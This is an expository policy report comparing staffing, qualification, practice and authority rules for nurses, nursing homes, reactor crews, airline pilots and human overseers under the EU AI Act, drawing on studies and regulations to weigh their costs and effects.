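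Queensland, Australia, provides a better test because researchers could observe hospitals before and after the state set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in some of them in 2016. In *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 27 hospitals subject to the ratios with 28 others that had similar patients. After two years, the odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by 11% at the hospitals with ratios and risen by 7% at the others, though the rise could be due to chance. Readmissions rose only at the comparison hospitals, and patients' stays shortened more where the ratios applied.

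Together, the two changes in mortality amount to a fall of about 17% relative to the comparison hospitals. Extra nurses may not account for all of it. McHugh and colleagues found that having one patient fewer per nurse lowered the odds of death by 7%, so a 17% fall would require about two and a half fewer patients per nurse, which is half the typical load of around five. Something else may have improved at those hospitals, or the true effect may be larger than 7%, since the margin of error runs from 1% to 14%. Queensland also chose which hospitals to include, and its health department helped to pay for the study.

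### How nursing homes met the minimum with cheaper staff

Rules for American nursing homes usually set a minimum number of hours of care per resident per day. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied new minimums in California and Ohio. Total nursing hours rose by 5% on average, but professional nurses worked a smaller share of them, because an hour from an aide counted as much as an hour from a professional nurse. Homes also cut indirect care staff, whose hours didn't count toward the minimum.

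A hypothetical example shows why a nursing home would do this. For each resident, the home provides one hour of care a day from nurses, who cost $40 an hour, and two hours from aides, who cost $20 an hour. The state then raises the daily minimum per resident from 3 hours to 3.2.

| Response | Nurse hours | Aide hours | Cost per resident per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.0 | 2.0 | $80 |
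| Add nurse time | 1.2 | 2.0 | $88 |
| Add aide time | 1.0 | 2.2 | $84 |
| Swap nurse time for aide time | 0.8 | 2.4 | $80 |

In the last row, the home obeys the law at no extra cost by cutting its nurses' time by a fifth. It has more staff but less of the training that helps someone recognize an infection early.

Residents nevertheless seem to have gained on balance. Chen and Grabowski found that inspectors cited homes for fewer severe failings, and that some conditions requiring intensive nursing care improved. Aides wash, feed and turn residents, and more of that work can prevent harm even if fewer nurses are watching. But *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, an English hospital study of 138,133 patients, found that each day with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average raised the risk of death by 3%. Deaths were higher when assistants were scarce, but also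 when there were unusually many. The extra assistants may not have caused any harm, since managers may send them when patients are sicker or nurses are missing, but the study gives no sign that assistants can substitute for nurses.

In 2018 California raised its nursing-home minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours of care per resident per day and required aides to provide at least 2.4 of those hours. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared California's homes with those in neighboring states. Total daily care rose by 0.18 hours per resident, and aides supplied about four fifths of the increase. Only about 70% of homes met the new requirement for aides, so homes can find it hard to meet a minimum even for the cheapest staff.

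### The repealed federal minimum

In 2024 the federal government tried to set both the number and the qualifications of nursing-home staff. Its rule required a registered nurse on site at all hours and 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides.

The rule was never enforced. In 2025 federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck down its main requirements, and in July Congress barred the government from enforcing them until September 30, 2034. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs, then removed the requirements from its regulations through its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), which took effect on February 2, 2026.

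CMS restored the older standard, which requires a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day whatever the size of the home. In a home with 100 residents, that comes to about five minutes per resident, compared with 33 minutes under the repealed rule. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger labor protections, cites federal findings that over half of nursing homes fell short of even the older standard on at least one day in 2018, and 7% on at least 30 days. Many states still set their own minimums.

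### Reactor crews and the NuScale exception

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum crews for reactors in regulation 10 CFR 50.54(m). It adopted the rule's present form in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. A plant with one operating reactor must have at least two licensed operators on each shift, and two licensed senior operators to direct them. A senior operator must always be in the control room, with another licensed person at the controls.

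The NRC also examines each operator before granting a license, and plants must retest operators regularly, partly on simulators. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking the controls again. In an emergency, a senior operator can approve departing from the plant's license conditions to protect the public.

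The regulation's staffing table does not cover running more than two reactors from one control room. NuScale Power wanted to run twelve. Its small reactors can shut down and cool themselves without operators, outside power or added water. The company first proposed six licensed operators for all twelve reactors, and in 2021 the NRC accepted three. NuScale supported its case with simulator tests in which crews had to deal with difficult failures.

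NuScale's control room would have three people for twelve reactors, which is slightly more operators per unit of electricity than a conventional control room has. Twelve modules of the design the NRC had certified would produce about 600 megawatts, while a typical large reactor produces 1,000 or more with a crew of four. The simulator tests don't show how a crew would behave after ten uneventful years, and no such plant has yet operated with three people.

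A newer framework, Part 53, makes this kind of exception routine. The NRC published it on March 30, 2026 (American Action Forum, *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*). Part 53 lets a company set the number of licensed operators by analyzing its own plant (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026). Under the older rules, unusual staffing plans needed an exemption. Companies can still use those rules instead (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

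Part 53 also relaxes operator qualifications at plants whose safety case doesn't rely on human action during an accident. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk Informed Technology Inclusive Regulatory Framework* reports that such plants can use "generally licensed" operators, whom the NRC does not license individually. If the safety case is right, the looser rules reduce safety only slightly. But the safety case covers only accidents the designers analyzed, and an experienced operator would be most useful in one they didn't foresee.

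### Two pilots and the practice of flying by hand

American and European rules require at least two pilots on a passenger jet. Large airliners once carried a flight engineer as well. As automation took over much of the engineer's work, manufacturers designed jets for a crew of two. Pilots' unions objected, but in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that a third crew member would not make the new jets safer, and airlines gradually stopped employing flight engineers.

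Manufacturers have since proposed going further by having one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Two people could then do a job that now takes three or four. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea and of flights with a single pilot throughout. In 2025 it concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot could take several minutes to wake fully and understand a problem. EASA stopped work on rules for reduced crews and turned to research on cockpits that could better support two pilots.

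NuScale could make its case partly because a reactor that cools itself can be left alone for a while, whereas a pilot or an automated system has to land an airliner. EASA found insufficient evidence that reduced crews would be as safe, and under its approach that was enough to keep the second pilot, even without a finding that reduced crews were dangerous.

Having two pilots doesn't help much if neither can fly when the automation stops. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. That was advice, but since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed and with unreliable airspeed readings.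 Pilots must also have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

These requirements may emphasize the wrong part of the skill. Stephen Casner and co-authors (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step and recognizing failed instruments. A pilot can make three good landings in 90 days with very little practice at these tasks. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the FAA had limited ability to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

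### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight of AI. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that mark students' work, screen job applicants or decide claims for public benefits.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, judging by the physicians in Pakistan who accepted wrong AI advice despite 20 hours of training.

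Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The requirement of authority addresses a weakness in Michigan's unemployment agency and in Robodebt, where staff recognized the error but could not get anyone to act. However, the organization decides who is competent. The Act sets no exam, license or minimum experience for overseers, and Article 26 doesn't stop an employer from declining to renew a troublesome overseer's contract.

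Like the state laws that require a human teacher, the Act generally sets no minimum number of overseers. A welfare agency could assign one trained official to oversee 10,000 automated decisions a month. A court might decide that this isn't effective oversight, but an inspector would have no staffing minimum to check it against.

The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because if each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and they work independently, both will confirm a false match 4% of the time. If the second reviewer follows the first in half of the cases, the figure rises to 12%. The check does not help with people the system fails to match. EU or national law can also waive it in policing,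 migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although authorities are most likely to use such systems in these fields.

None of these oversight duties is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as education, hiring and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
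| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The first group had been due to start in August 2026. Older systems outside the public sector are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private college could therefore buy an essay-marking system in November 2027 and use it for years without assigning a competent overseer, provided the developer didn't significantly change the design. AI products change often, so most systems may not stay exempt for long, but the exemption gives developers and buyers a reason to avoid major updates.

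The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. Organizations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now "support the development" of that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Union said the old duty was a burden, especially for small companies.

### What each rule fixes

The table compares the rules by what they require. Practice means recent or regular use of a skill.

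| Rule | Number | Qualification | Practice | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California hospital ratios | Patients per nurse | Nursing license | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nursing-home minimums studied in California and Ohio | Hours per resident | Aides count as much as nurses | Not covered | Not covered |
| Conventional US reactors | Crew per shift | Individual license | Minimum shifts and retests | Senior operator can depart from license conditions in an emergency |
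| Airline flight crews | Two pilots | Pilot's license | Recent landings and simulator training | Captain has the final say |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Two people, for biometric matches | "Necessary" competence and training | Not covered | Power to override the system |

Minimum staffing levels give staff time to check, and qualifications make them more likely to recognize an error. Practice maintains that ability, and authority lets them act on what they see. Reactor and airline rules cover all four, perhaps because a single failure in either industry can kill many people and make the news. Aviation also protects reporting, since American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty.

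Nursing shows that staffing rules need to set both a number and a qualification. Skill mix rose under California's hospital law, which counted licensed nurses, but fell under the nursing-home rules, which counted everyone who gave direct care. California's minimum for full-time college faculty has the same problem, because a college can meet it no matter how many adjuncts it hires.

A license is also a crude measure of skill. A nurse in her first month counts toward a hospital ratio as much as one with twenty years' experience. *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*, a Korean study, cites research in which mortality after heart surgery was 18% higher when more than a third of intensive-care nurses had under two years' experience there. But requiring experience doesn't necessarily help. After the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009, the United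 States began requiring about 1,500 flying hours of most new airline pilots, though both pilots on that flight already had more.

The rules also depend on enforcement. Almost a third of the hospitals in the Korean study had fewer nurses than the law required. Airlines and reactor operators have a stronger reason to comply, because a regulator can ground an aircraft or shut down a plant. Closing a hospital ward for lack of nurses, by contrast, could hurt the patients the rule is meant to protect.

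### Cost, shortages and outdated minimums

Employers usually object first to the cost. In Queensland, shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost. But a public health system both pays the nurses and keeps the savings, whereas an American hospital may lose income when fewer patients are readmitted. California's law put substantial financial pressure on some hospitals.

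Nursing-home owners have long warned that staffing minimums would force homes to close. Rachel Werner and co-authors tested this using 14 years of data on nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states, half of them without a minimum. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute that Werner directs, reports that state minimums raised staffing without causing closures. Labor costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but net patient revenue rose by about $546,000. Werner called the extra revenue a bit of a mystery. States may have raised their payments, or homes may have attracted better-paying patients. If higher state payments explain it, taxpayers covered the cost, and a minimum without new money might have led to closures. The extra staff were again mainly aides and practical nurses, so the study offers little evidence on the cost of requiring registered nurses. Werner opposed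 the repeal of the federal rule in formal comments.

A shortage of nurses is a more serious objection, since employers can't meet a staffing rule if there aren't enough nurses to hire. CMS cites a forecast that by 2037 rural areas will have 13% fewer registered nurses than they need, and cities 5% fewer. Rural and tribal nursing homes told CMS they could not find the staff, even with the exemptions in the 2024 rule. California's hospitals did find nurses, but 43% of nurses there reported more use of temporary staff, and wages grew faster than in other states. Some of the nurses those hospitals found may have come from places that needed them just as much.

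Bad jobs cause part of the shortage. Penn LDI reports that American nursing assistants have a median income of $30,586 and turnover approaching 100% a year. In the study by Aiken and colleagues, 29% of Californian nurses had high burnout, compared with 34% in New Jersey and 36% in Pennsylvania. Two thirds of California's staff nurses thought the law made nurses more likely to stay. These answers suggest that a staffing minimum can keep some people in the profession, though they are opinions rather than resignation figures.

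Governments can also pay for staffing instead of requiring it. Japan pays hospitals more for wards with one nurse to seven patients, and the number of nurses rose after it introduced that rate. Illinois began paying nursing homes more for higher staffing, and *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (2026) found modest improvements in some aspects of residents' health. A home that can't find nurses goes without the extra money rather than closing, but the worst-staffed homes may not improve.

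The third objection is that a fixed minimum can stay in force after the reason for it has gone. If European countries had required by law that two radiologists read each mammogram, hospitals could not have adopted the AI-supported method that the MASAI trial tested. California's nurse-to-patient ratios have the same weakness, because they stay the same however much monitoring equipment improves. Fixed minimums can be changed, as the requirement for a flight engineer was, but only if someone reviews them.

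The NRC and EASA deal with this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants a smaller crew. The process can take years. NuScale applied for approval of its design at the end of 2016 and won approval for the three-person crew in 2021, and an AI developer might release several new models in that time. The regulator also needs enough experts of its own to judge the tests.
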